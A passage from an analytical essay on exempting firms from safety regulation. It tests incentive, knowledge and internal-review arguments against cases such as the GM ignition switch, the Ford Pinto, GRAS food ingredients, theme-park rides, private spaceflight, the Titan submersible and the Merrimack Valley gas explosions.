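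These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes its whole expected liability. If a court would treat the precaution in the example as proper care, buying it saves the firm 2 per cent of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is still too little to justify the purchase. The firm would buy it only if the chance of disaster without it were above 3 per cent.

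Limited assets also affect which activities a firm takes up. Shavell describes an electricity company with assets of $100 million whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people. It is also unlikely to insure itself fully by choice. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear.

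The last row of the table shows that wealth alone does not solve the problem. Shavell points out that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace to its source or spread thinly over many people, as often happens with health and environmental risks. A company that could easily pay for all the harm it causes may then take as little care as a much poorer one.

The formula also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In a large company, the people who decide on a precaution may have changed jobs or retired by the time a court awards damages, which the shareholders pay. Liability then works only if the company makes its current staff care about future damages.

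### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with a fatal defect, even though the company was large, its victims sued and its own lawyers warned it of the cost. It recalled about 2.6 million Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars, mostly from the 2003 to 2007 model years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Their ignition switches turned too easily. If the key slipped to the accessory position while the car was moving, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

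GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved the switch although it fell far below GM's own specification. Other engineers soon learned that the cars stalled. Those who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not consider them a safety problem, because they did not realise that a stall also disabled the airbags. Several committees debated whether the possible fixes were worth the money.

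In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. Investigators therefore believed the switch had never changed, and for years could not understand why accident data differed so much before and after the 2008 model year. In 2007 GM staff began to notice that airbags were failing to inflate, and people outside the company connected the failures to the switch that same year.

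By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that it might have to pay punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish a defendant. Valukas found that the investigation still proceeded without urgency. GM's staff did not understand that the part had changed until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them. The company took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

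Insurance Journal (2014) reported at least 13 deaths when the inquiry's findings came out, but GM later paid compensation for 124. It also forfeited $900 million to the US government, about $350 for each of the 2.6 million cars.

The case does not show that GM judged deaths cheaper than a recall. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence of any employee trading safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Valukas's explanation of the committees is consistent with this, since engineers who thought the problem was an inconvenience would not have weighed deaths against the cost of a new switch. The threat of liability could not influence them because they did not know there was anything to be liable for.

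The 2011 warning is stronger evidence against the incentive premise. By then GM's own lawyers had told it about the penalty that is supposed to make firms careful, and it still took more than two years to act. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from an association of former federal prosecutors, quotes the inquiry's finding that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that it was very hard to identify who had decided anything. GM dismissed 15 employees in 2014, including a vice president and a senior product liability lawyer, but for most of the preceding decade nobody at the company had faced any such consequence over the switch.

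GM's 2009 bankruptcy complicated the question of who should pay, because many of the cars were built before it. Michigan Public (2014) quotes a victims' lawyer, Hilliard, objecting to the position that GM "did not sell" a 2006 Cobalt, apparently on the grounds that a legally different company had built it. The threat of damages is weaker if a reorganisation may remove the debt before it falls due.

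The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, disputed the inquiry's account. It wrote to Valukas, who chaired a law firm that regularly represented GM, that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. It argued that he had left out documents showing that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect, as well as death and injury reports that had revealed the problem as early as 2004. If the group is right, the incentive premise is even weaker, because managers knew of the danger for a decade and the prospect of paying for it did not make them act.

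But GM was always regulated too. Federal law required it to recall cars with safety defects, and that duty did not lead to a recall any sooner than liability did.

### The Ford Pinto and the misread memo

Critics of the exemption also often cite the Ford Pinto. Walesh, writing in Machine Design in 2022, says that Ford's engineers could have removed the risk of fuel-tank explosions for $11 a car, but that they and their managers decided it would be cheaper to settle claims. If this is true, the Pinto would be a clear example of a firm leaving a danger in place because liability cost it too little.

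The story comes from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which blamed eight years of delay on an internal cost-benefit analysis. The article also reproduced figures from a Ford memo. By those figures, a change costing $11 a vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. At $200,000 a death, $67,000 an injury and $700 a vehicle, the benefit came to $49.5 million, compared with a cost of $137 million.

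Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected this account in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to a summary by the legal blog Overlawyered, Schwartz showed that the memo concerned American cars in general, dealt with fires after rollovers instead of rear-end collisions, and did not consider Ford's liability to victims. The figures that Mother Jones printed support much of this. Their heading refers to a federal rollover test, and they cover 12.5 million cars and light trucks, when only a little over two million Pintos were on the road.

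The Pinto's safety record was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a later article on the ethics of the case, collects the statistics that Schwartz used. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year for every million cars in use, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. Its overall death rate was slightly below the average for the smallest class of car in 1975 and 1976. But its fatality rate in rear-end fires from 1975 to 1980 was about 22 per cent above that of other compacts. Schwartz warned against reading much into that comparison, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which did not have its fuel tank at the back.

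None of this clears Ford of blame. The California appeal court's opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), describes how a 1972 Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. According to Case Briefs Co's summary for law students, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, Ford's most senior managers went ahead with production although they knew that the fuel tank could rupture at low speeds and that most of the fixes cost between $5 and $15.

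The evidence therefore supports the charge that Ford's managers accepted a danger they could have reduced cheaply. The memo does not show that they did so because they had compared the cost with future damages, which is the popular charge.

In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Ford had to pay only $3.5 million of the punitive award, as Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) points out. A manager choosing a fuel tank years earlier could hardly have predicted either punitive figure, whereas the firm in Shavell's model knows what an accident will cost it.

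The reaction to the memo exposed another problem with the theory of liability, which assumes that firms will compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. California's Supreme Court had encouraged manufacturers to make this comparison in a decision two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury. But Schwartz believed that many companies hesitated to do so because jurors found it unconscionable. A company that expects a jury to punish it for writing down the comparison may choose not to make it.

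### The case for liability

Liability still has advantages over a government standard, mainly that no official has to understand the technology. In Shavell's 1983 model, a regulator who knows only the average risk must set one standard for everyone. Firms that pose less risk than average then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little. Under liability, each firm can match its spending to the risk it knows it creates.

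Lawsuits can also address dangers that no rule covers. A plaintiff's expert found the change in GM's switch. In the Pinto case, lawyers preparing claims against Ford passed information to the Center for Auto Safety, which asked NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 1977, and in 1978 Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars. Both defects came to light partly because victims had a financial reason to look for them, but the search began only after people had died.

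Liability may also be cheaper to run. Shavell (2012) notes that a court examines a firm's conduct only when harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check firms regardless. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that lawsuits suit very rare events and regulation suits firms that are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A rare disaster that would bankrupt the firm fits both descriptions. In the $100 billion example, though, the money saved on inspections would have to be enormous to make up for the precaution the firm does not buy.

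Compulsory insurance is the best answer to that example. Suppose the law made the $10 billion firm insure itself for the full $100 billion. A fair premium would be $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so the firm would spend $300 million on the precaution to save $1 billion in premiums. However, this works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the fully insured firm has no reason to take care, whereas without insurance it would at least have its own $10 billion at risk.

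An insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but how well the company trains its operators is harder to check. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that insurance requirements can shut out firms with few assets even when their work would be worthwhile.

Insurance of this kind would also change what an exemption means, because an insurer that inspects a factory and charges more for bad practice is an outside body checking the firm against a standard. The existing clauses for manufacturers in Florida, Massachusetts and Ontario provide no such check.

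Shavell himself concludes that the law should usually combine liability with regulation. The government can then set a lower standard than it would with regulation alone, because the threat of liability will push the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms are very unlikely to be sued, or have very little to lose compared with the harm they could do, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer model a world in which both courts and regulators make mistakes. They find that it can be efficient for regulation to replace lawsuits altogether when an activity benefits society by more than the harm a careless firm might cause.

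Liability does better in all these comparisons if firms know how dangerous their work is. Shavell relaxed that assumption in an extension of the 1983 model, in which the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not. Firms that underestimate the danger then take even less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to, and a government standard can correct the mistake. GM's engineers made this kind of mistake when they treated a stalling car as an inconvenience.

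## What firms know: food ingredients, amusement rides, private spaceflight and the Titan submersible

GM misjudged its own ignition switch, which is a problem for the knowledge premise, the claim that a firm knows its technology best. Firms usually do know best how their products work. A company knows what its product contains, how its staff built it and what went wrong in tests, while an official has to ask. But nobody may know how dangerous the product is until someone does the research, and the company may not have done it.

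Makers of food ingredients, large theme parks in Florida and operators of private spacecraft all benefit from exemptions that leave safety judgements largely to them. The submersible *Titan* had no exemption of its own but operated in a gap between laws. The four questions about a safety law have these answers:

| Activity | Who writes the standard? | Who checks compliance? | Who can stop the activity? | Who pays for harm? |
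|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe" | Congress, in general terms; the maker decides what evidence is enough | The maker or experts it hires | The regulator, if it learns of the ingredient | The maker, if someone traces the illness to it |
| Rides at large Florida parks | Mostly the park and industry bodies | The park's own inspectors | Mainly the park | The park |
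| Private spacecraft (safety of people aboard) | The operator | The operator | The regulator, mainly to protect bystanders or after an accident | The operator, within the limits of passengers' waivers |
| *Titan* | The company | The company | In practice, the company | The company, which closed soon afterwards |

### Food ingredients

Until 1958 an American food company could add a new chemical to its products without telling anyone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to prove the chemical harmful before it could take the food off the market. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* (Cronin, 2025) explains that the 1958 Food Additives Amendment reversed the burden, requiring the maker to prove an additive safe and obtain the FDA's approval. Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), with ingredients such as oil and vinegar in mind.

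The FDA has interpreted the exception as letting manufacturers decide that a substance is GRAS without informing the agency. For decades it also made many formal GRAS decisions itself, but these took time and staff, and after 1997 it switched to voluntary notices. If a notice satisfies the FDA, the agency replies that it has "no questions". If not, it can reply that the company has not shown a sufficient basis for its conclusion. A company that expects the second answer can ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice and may then keep selling the ingredient. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), 231 of the 1,215 notices resolved so far ended with the company asking the FDA to stop. Some of those companies may only have needed time to gather more data, but the law did not require them to stop selling in the meantime.

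The exception for substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) fits badly with the premise that firms know the most about their products. A substance is GRAS only if its safety is common knowledge among scientists in the field, so a maker's private expertise should not be enough. Yet if a maker tells nobody about a new ingredient, other scientists have no chance to dispute its safety.

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made these judgements in the 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety assessment in 22.4 per cent of them, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13.3 per cent, and an expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant in the remaining 64.3 per cent. No company used a standing panel chosen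 by a third party, which the researchers considered the arrangement least open to conflicts of interest.

The same experts also served repeatedly. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, which had an average of 3.5 members. More than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts.

The study did not test whether any of the judgements were wrong, and it acknowledges that a person with a conflict of interest may still act with integrity. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* replied that the researchers should have been pleased to see the busiest panellist involved, since he was a distinguished toxicologist and a former editor of a leading journal. He may well have been the best person for the job, but a company choosing its own judge has little reason to pick one who often says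 no. The sample also includes only judgements that companies were willing to show the FDA. In 2011, Neltner and a different group of colleagues estimated that manufacturers had cleared about 1,000 other substances without notifying the agency, and nobody outside those companies can say how sound those judgements were.

In 2017 the FDA published draft advice on how to choose a panel without conflicts of interest. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) found that none of the panels convened from 2018 to 2020 had followed this advice. Seven people held 46 per cent of the panel seats across the 403 notices studied, which dated from 2015 to 2020. Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2013 study and had long campaigned for reform, but their figures came from public notices.

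Sometimes a company has made no judgement at all. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who had drunk caffeinated alcoholic drinks, the FDA asked four makers whether they had concluded that this use of caffeine was GRAS, and none had. One sent a notice the following year, which the FDA found insufficient, and all four appear to have removed the caffeine. Neltner and colleagues found no other case in those 15 years in which the FDA had asked a company for a judgement it had not submitted.

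Tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American plant, shows how little a company may know about an ingredient. In spring 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest used it in a frozen lentil and leek dish and sold about 28,000 packets. Customers began to report stomach pain and signs of liver trouble, and the company recalled the dish on June 17. FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022) counted 393 reports of illness, 133 hospitalisations and no deaths.

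Daily Harvest's own inquiry identified tara flour as a possible cause of the outbreak, but the FDA could not confirm this. Its tests of the dish found nothing significant, and Food Safety News' *FDA says tara flour was likely behind illnesses tied to Daily Harvest* (2023) quotes the agency's conclusion that the specific cause "could not be determined". FDA (2024) repeated that the agency had no evidence that the flour caused the outbreak. The agency nonetheless decided that tara flour was not GRAS, because there was too little data on its use in food and no history of safe use.

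The flour's Peruvian manufacturer had apparently tested it for toxicity only once before exporting it, in a six-week feeding study in rats, according to a letter by William Marler, a lawyer for people who fell ill, quoted in Food Safety News' *FDA determines that tara flour is not safe*. The flour may have seemed familiar because of a related ingredient, tara gum. The gum comes from another part of the same seed, and the FDA considers its safety well established, as National Law Review's *FDA Concludes Tara Flour Not GRAS* (2024) notes. Even if the flour turns out to be harmless, the companies that sold it lacked the evidence to know that, and the law did not require them to show the FDA what evidence they had.

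Liability is unlikely to fill this gap. The outbreak was unusually easy to notice because people fell ill soon after eating one product from one company. Most harm from additives would be slower and more scattered, and The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) points out that it is often hard to link a health problem to a particular additive.

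Federal reform began in March 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending the sale of GRAS substances without notifying the agency. On August 10, 2026, the FDA proposed a rule that would require these notices. The public can comment until December 9, 2026, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Fact Sheet*, so the current system remains in force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists inadequate safety analyses by companies among the FDA's reasons for the proposal.

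Under the rule, the FDA would learn much more about what is in food but gain little new power. A company could start selling an ingredient before sending the notice. For an ingredient already on the market, it could use a shorter form that leaves out the safety data. If a company sent no notice, the FDA would take that into account when deciding which substances to examine. In *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked* (Perrone, 2026), Susan Mayne, who used to run the FDA's food programme, said the agency would still not review most of the ingredients that companies had cleared themselves. The acting FDA commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that only Congress could make review compulsory. Even the duty to notify may not survive, since the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *Self-GRAS No More?*, expects a significant legal challenge.

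New York's legislature has gone further on disclosure, passing a bill that would make companies give the state their safety evidence for GRAS substances they had cleared themselves. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the Assembly followed by 106 votes to 32 in April 2026 (The Daily Intake, *New York Assembly Passes GRAS Bill*, 2026). The consumer group CSPI (2026) was still urging the governor to sign it in August.

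### Amusement rides

Florida's agriculture department inspects travelling rides every time they move and permanent ones twice a year. It does not inspect rides at parks with more than 1,000 employees and inspectors on staff, according to the Florida Senate's staff analysis *Amusement Rides* (2020). This exemption covers the biggest parks, including Disney World and Universal Orlando. It is decades old, and the Florida Legislature's wording in force in 1997 also required the department to approve the parks' inspectors.

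The premise that firms know more than regulators is most plausible here. Disney and Universal employ large teams of ride engineers, and a state official who sees a roller coaster twice a year is unlikely to understand it as well as the people who maintain it every night. State inspection also has a mixed record. In March 2022, 14-year-old Tyre Sampson fell to his death from a state-inspected drop tower in Orlando. Engineers hired by the state found that someone had adjusted the sensors on his seat so that the ride could start with the harness too far open. The legislature responded with several changes to the ride law. Many took effect in July 2023, according to *Attention FAA Members Under Regulatory Authority of FDACS* (2023), a notice from the Florida Attractions Association, the parks' trade group.

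But the number of employees is weak evidence of how good a park's inspectors are, and the exemption makes outsiders rely on the park's own account when something goes wrong. On September 17, 2025, Kevin Rodriguez Zavala, 32, died after riding the Stardust Racers roller coaster at Universal's Epic Universe, which had opened that May. The medical examiner attributed the death to multiple blunt impact injuries and ruled it an accident. Universal said the ride had worked properly and its staff had followed procedure. State officials who attended the investigation said their findings agreed with the company's, and the ride reopened in early October.

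Universal may be right. The death does not show that its inspectors missed a fault, or that a state inspector would have found one. But the state had no inspection history of its own to check the company's account against. It normally learns about injuries at the exempt parks mainly from the parks' brief quarterly reports, which cover only injuries that keep someone in hospital for at least 24 hours.

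Kansas required a yearly inspection but let permanent parks use their own inspectors, without requiring a staff comparable to Disney's or Universal's. The state mostly just audited the records. In 2014 the Schlitterbahn water park in Kansas City opened Verrückt, then the tallest water slide in the world. On August 7, 2016, a raft left the slide and struck a metal hoop that held up the safety netting, killing ten-year-old Caleb Schwab.

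Neither of the slide's main designers was a qualified engineer. Prosecutors alleged that they had worked largely by trial and error, that the slide had injured at least 13 other people and that the company had concealed evidence of its dangers. The indictment quoted one of the designers, John Schooley, as saying that the slide would not be so spectacular if they knew how to build it. A judge dismissed the charges in 2019 because the prosecutors had shown the grand jury improper evidence, including dramatised television footage, so no trial tested the allegations. But the designers' lack of qualifications was never a secret. If an outside reviewer had been required to approve the design, the reviewer could have discovered it by asking.

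Kansas tightened its law in 2017, requiring qualified inspectors and reports of serious injuries. In *A Tale of Two Paradigms*, Golden (2018) lists amusement rides among the fields where the public does not yet recognise the value of a licensed engineer. Verrückt fits that argument better than the Florida deaths do, because nobody has shown that a lack of engineering skill caused the deaths in Florida.

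### Private spaceflight

For private spacecraft, Congress used the knowledge premise as a reason to delay regulation. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 lets the FAA license launches and protect people on the ground, but bars it from regulating the safety of those on board. The FAA may restrict a design or practice only after that design or practice has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or contributed to an event that nearly did. Operators must warn passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent to the risk. Several states, including Florida and Virginia, also limit passengers' right to sue.

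Supporters call the ban a "learning period". In 2004 hardly anyone had flown on a private spacecraft, and the companies were trying very different designs. A rule written then might have locked in a poor design or blocked a safer one. James Oberstar, a House Democrat, objected that the government would be waiting for people to die before it acted, which he called a "tombstone mentality".

Congress meant the ban to last eight years but extended it in 2012 and 2015, then several times for short periods. In 2024 it set the expiry date at January 1, 2028, which brings the ban's total length to more than 23 years. RAND, a research organisation, advised in 2023 that Congress should let the ban lapse. By then companies had carried passengers on suborbital and orbital flights, which weakened the original reason for the ban, although each company still flew only a few vehicles of its own design.

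The ban has always rested on the assumption that companies would learn from experience and share what they learned. The crash of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built for Virgin Galactic, is a test of whether they learn from experience. The plane's tail could swing upwards to slow it on its return. On October 31, 2014, during a test flight over California, the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the tail at about 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of waiting until 1.4. Air pressure forced the tail up and the plane broke apart. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, survived with serious injuries.

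The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2015 that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. The company's engineers knew that unlocking the tail too early would be catastrophic, but the only written evidence the NTSB found that they had told the pilots was a 2010 email and a 2011 presentation slide. Their hazard analysis assumed that trained pilots would act correctly at the right time. Aircraft designers had been guarding against pilot error for decades, so Scaled could have learned to do the same without any experience of spaceflight. Virgin Galactic later added a device to stop pilots from unlocking the tail at the wrong moment.

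The FAA did little better. Its rules for protecting the public already required Scaled to analyse the risk of human error, but the agency approved the first permit without noticing that the analysis was inadequate. When it did notice, it waived the requirement, although Scaled had not asked it to. Some of the agency's technical staff told the NTSB that managers had removed questions that did not seem to concern public safety. The ban probably encouraged this by making officials separate the crew's safety from that of people below, even though the same mistake could endanger both.

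This is mixed evidence on whether to lift the ban. The agency did not enforce an existing rule about human error. But the missing safeguard was simple, and an outside engineer with no special knowledge of rocket planes could have asked what would happen if the co-pilot pulled the lever too soon.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with a hull made partly of carbon fibre. Most deep-diving passenger submersibles have a certificate from a classification society, a private body that publishes design rules, reviews the plans, witnesses the tests and inspects the vessel in service. *Titan* had no certificate from a classification society or from the US Coast Guard, which normally inspects submersibles that carry even one paying passenger. OceanGate did not register *Titan* in any country,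 dived in international waters and called its customers "mission specialists".

The company defended this in a 2019 blog post, arguing that most accidents at sea come from operator mistakes, which classification does little to prevent, and that classification societies could take years to approve a new design. It called explaining every innovation to outsiders before testing it "anathema to rapid innovation". Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, told *Smithsonian* magazine that the industry's rules had made commercial submersibles "obscenely safe" but had also stopped them from developing.

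This argument has some merit, because a classification society had no established rules for a carbon-fibre hull like Titan's and its engineers would have needed time to learn about it. But a society can still test a prototype by agreeing with the maker on what the hull must withstand. In a 2018 letter addressed to Rush, more than three dozen submersible experts warned that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urged it to put its prototype through a test programme with an outside body.

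OceanGate offered its own monitoring system as the substitute, with sensors on the hull that would detect the sound of breaking fibres and measure strain so that the pilot could turn back in time. In 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, doubted that the sensors would give enough warning and asked OceanGate to scan the hull for flaws. OceanGate fired him. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. He later dropped the complaint as part of a settlement.

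On June 18, 2023, *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck, killing all five people aboard, including Rush. In August 2025 the Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded that the disaster was preventable. It blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, as well as a workplace culture in which staff feared dismissal for raising concerns. It found that the company had avoided scrutiny through intimidation, its good reputation and legal allowances for scientific research. The board also criticised the government for gaps in the law on novel submersibles and for failing to follow up Lochridge's complaint properly.

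The submersible's warning system had produced a warning. People aboard heard a loud bang near the end of a dive in July 2022, and the system's strain readings changed on later dives. Rush thought the bang was the hull shifting in its frame. OceanGate did not investigate properly, kept using the submersible and then stored it outdoors through a Canadian winter.

The NTSB's report, published in October 2025, is the stronger evidence of the two against the knowledge premise. It found that the hull had several manufacturing flaws and was not as strong or durable as it needed to be. Because OceanGate had not tested *Titan* adequately, it did not know how strong the hull was. Its analysis of the sensor data was also flawed, so it did not realise that the bang was a sign of damage and that *Titan* should not dive again. Rush was apparently mistaken about this rather than lying, since he boarded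 the submersible himself, even though he had a very strong incentive to know whether the hull was safe.

### When a firm's knowledge helps the public

Firms often know more about their products than officials do. Scaled understood its tail mechanism better than the FAA did, and Universal knows more about its roller coasters than Florida does. This is a good reason to let firms design their own products, but it doesn't justify letting them keep their safety evidence to themselves, because officials who know less depend more on what firms disclose.

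Knowledge helps the public only if the firm looks for it, discloses it and acts on it. The makers and sellers of tara flour had not looked hard enough. Scaled had found the danger but neither made sure its pilots understood it nor protected the vehicle against it. OceanGate dismissed a manager who asked for more tests. A law can require a firm to test its product and report the results without prescribing a design. Such a law would also be practical for technologies too new for detailed standards, for which exemptions seem most attractive.

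Disclosure also creates work for the government, which has to read what firms send. The FDA's proposed rule would let the agency extend its review of a GRAS notice by a second 90 days, which Gibson Dunn takes as a sign that the agency expects to struggle with the volume. The FDA has not estimated how many more staff it would need.

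## Internal review: gas and structural failures with and without licensed engineers

Most engineering plans never reach an official. A firm's own engineers and managers check them. The third premise of the argument for exemption is that they do this about as well as an outside body would. Gas utilities are a good test of this premise because they employ experienced engineers and have written procedures for reviewing plans, and in 2018 most states let them build without a licensed engineer's seal.

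On September 13, 2018, a pipe replacement by Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of Indiana-based NiSource, set off fires and explosions in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley. An 18-year-old died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. Another 22 people went to hospital, and the fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. The crew had followed a plan that Columbia Gas reviewed and approved.

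### How high-pressure gas reached the houses

According to the final report of the federal investigation, NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), gas entered the system at about 75 pounds per square inch (psi), and 14 regulator stations reduced this to about 0.5 psi, which household appliances could use directly. Federal rules did not require a separate pressure regulator at each house on such a system, so customers depended on the stations to control the pressure.

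A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself. A small pipe called a sensing line connects it to the main it supplies, and when the pressure in that main falls, the valve opens wider. Each station had two regulators in a row, the second as a backup. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines of both regulators ran to the same cast-iron main, which Columbia Gas was replacing. The accident then happened in four steps:

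1. In 2016 the company installed a new plastic main and connected it to the old one, so that both carried gas at the same pressure. The sensing lines stayed on the old main.
2. Shortly before 4 p.m. on September 13, 2018, a contractor's crew working about half a mile from the station closed the valves between the two mains and cut the pipe that joined them.
3. The pressure in the old main, now cut off, began to fall. Both regulators opened wider in response.
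4. The extra gas went into the new main, so the pressure in the old one kept falling. The regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into pipes meant for 0.5 psi.

More than an hour later, a Columbia Gas supervisor measured 2.5 psi at a house near the work site, about five times the normal pressure. The company's control centre in Ohio had received its first alarm at 4:04 p.m., but its staff could only watch the pressure and telephone a technician, because they could not operate the valves remotely. A technician shut off the regulators at Winthrop Avenue at about 4:30.

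No equipment had failed, and when investigators tested the regulators afterwards, they worked as designed. The backup gave no protection because it took its reading from the same pipe as the regulator it was backing up. Engineers call this a common mode failure, in which a single event defeats both a safeguard and its backup. Almost the same accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, though nobody died. A gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main with the sensing lines still attached and sent high-pressure gas into more than 750 customers' lines.

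### How the plan passed three reviews

The engineer who planned the work had joined Columbia Gas in 2014, soon after earning a mechanical engineering degree, and had about a year's experience when he took on the project. He had no licence and had not worked long enough to sit the final examination for one. He relied largely on the company's electronic maps, which did not show sensing lines. Paper records in the Lawrence office and the books that technicians carried in their vehicles did show them. The people who knew most about the lines worked in the measurement and regulation department, which maintained the stations.

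Before construction, Columbia Gas held constructability reviews, in which several departments check a plan for errors and omissions, but the measurement and regulation department did not take part. The engineering and construction departments had to sign the review form, while measurement and regulation did not. Two months after the explosions, NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) reported that the company's checklists let the engineering department decide who else should see its plans. The specialists most likely to notice the engineer's mistake would therefore see the plan only if he thought the job affected their department, and he did not.

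Staff signed the review in March 2016, January 2017 and December 2017. The only record of the third review is a new set of signatures on the form for the second. The construction leader who signed all three knew about the sensing lines. In October 2016 he had emailed the measurement and regulation department to say that crews would "eventually" be moving them to the new pipe, but nobody wrote a work order to move them. The engineer later swore that he had also discussed the lines with that department and believed afterward that his own department had nothing more to do. The company did not require anyone to record such conversations.

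NiSource partly blamed a long delay caused by city restrictions on the work, during which nearly all the project's staff changed. The NTSB rejected this explanation because the plan would have had the same result if crews had carried it out two years earlier.

The engineer's supervisor and the director of field engineering, both licensed engineers, also approved the project. Neither was in responsible charge of the work or sealed the plans. The supervisor told investigators that he did not look at every step of every project. The director reviewed routine work only in outline and left the details to the supervisor and the engineer. A licence therefore made little difference at Columbia Gas when its holder did not have to do what a seal requires.

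NiSource also knew about the danger. In 2014 one of its crews in Kentucky narrowly missed a sensing line while digging. In 2015 the company warned its staff in writing that a regulator cut off from its sensing line would open and could cause a "catastrophic event". The warning told staff to consult measurement and regulation only when digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away. The engineer had been trained on the warning, but he told investigators that his plans typically did not cover sensing lines unless a project involved replacing a station. NiSource therefore satisfied the knowledge premise, but its internal review still failed because its procedure did not require anyone to apply what the company knew to this plan.

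Investigators could not determine whether Columbia Gas had dropped another safeguard. The NTSB reported in 2018 that, until about four years earlier, the company had required a technician to monitor the pressure during such work. NiSource denied ever having such a policy and submitted sworn statements from 18 employees. By the final report, a current and a former employee had recalled technicians doing this, but investigators found no document requiring it. Nobody was standing by to close the valves on the day of the explosions.

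### Whether a seal would have prevented the explosions

In 2018 the NTSB wrote that a review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. It urged Massachusetts to end the licensing exemption for utility work. The NTSB was more cautious in its final report, finding that a seal "would illustrate" that a qualified professional had approved the plans. It gave the probable cause as the company's "weak engineering management" and named inadequate protection against high pressure as a contributing factor, but did not list the exemption as either.

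The 2018 statement combines two remedies, so we cannot infer from it how much the seal would have added. Someone from measurement and regulation might have caught the mistake without a licence, and a licensed engineer using the same maps might have missed it. But the supervisor had worked in gas engineering for decades and approved a plan he had not read step by step. If he had been in responsible charge, the risk of losing his licence for sealing an unread plan would have given him a strong reason to read it and ask where the sensing lines were.

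Other measures could also have prevented the accident. The NTSB concluded that a formal risk assessment would have identified the error. It recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and trace the consequences of each. It also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require pressure protection that a single mistake cannot defeat, which would have kept the houses safe even with a bad plan.

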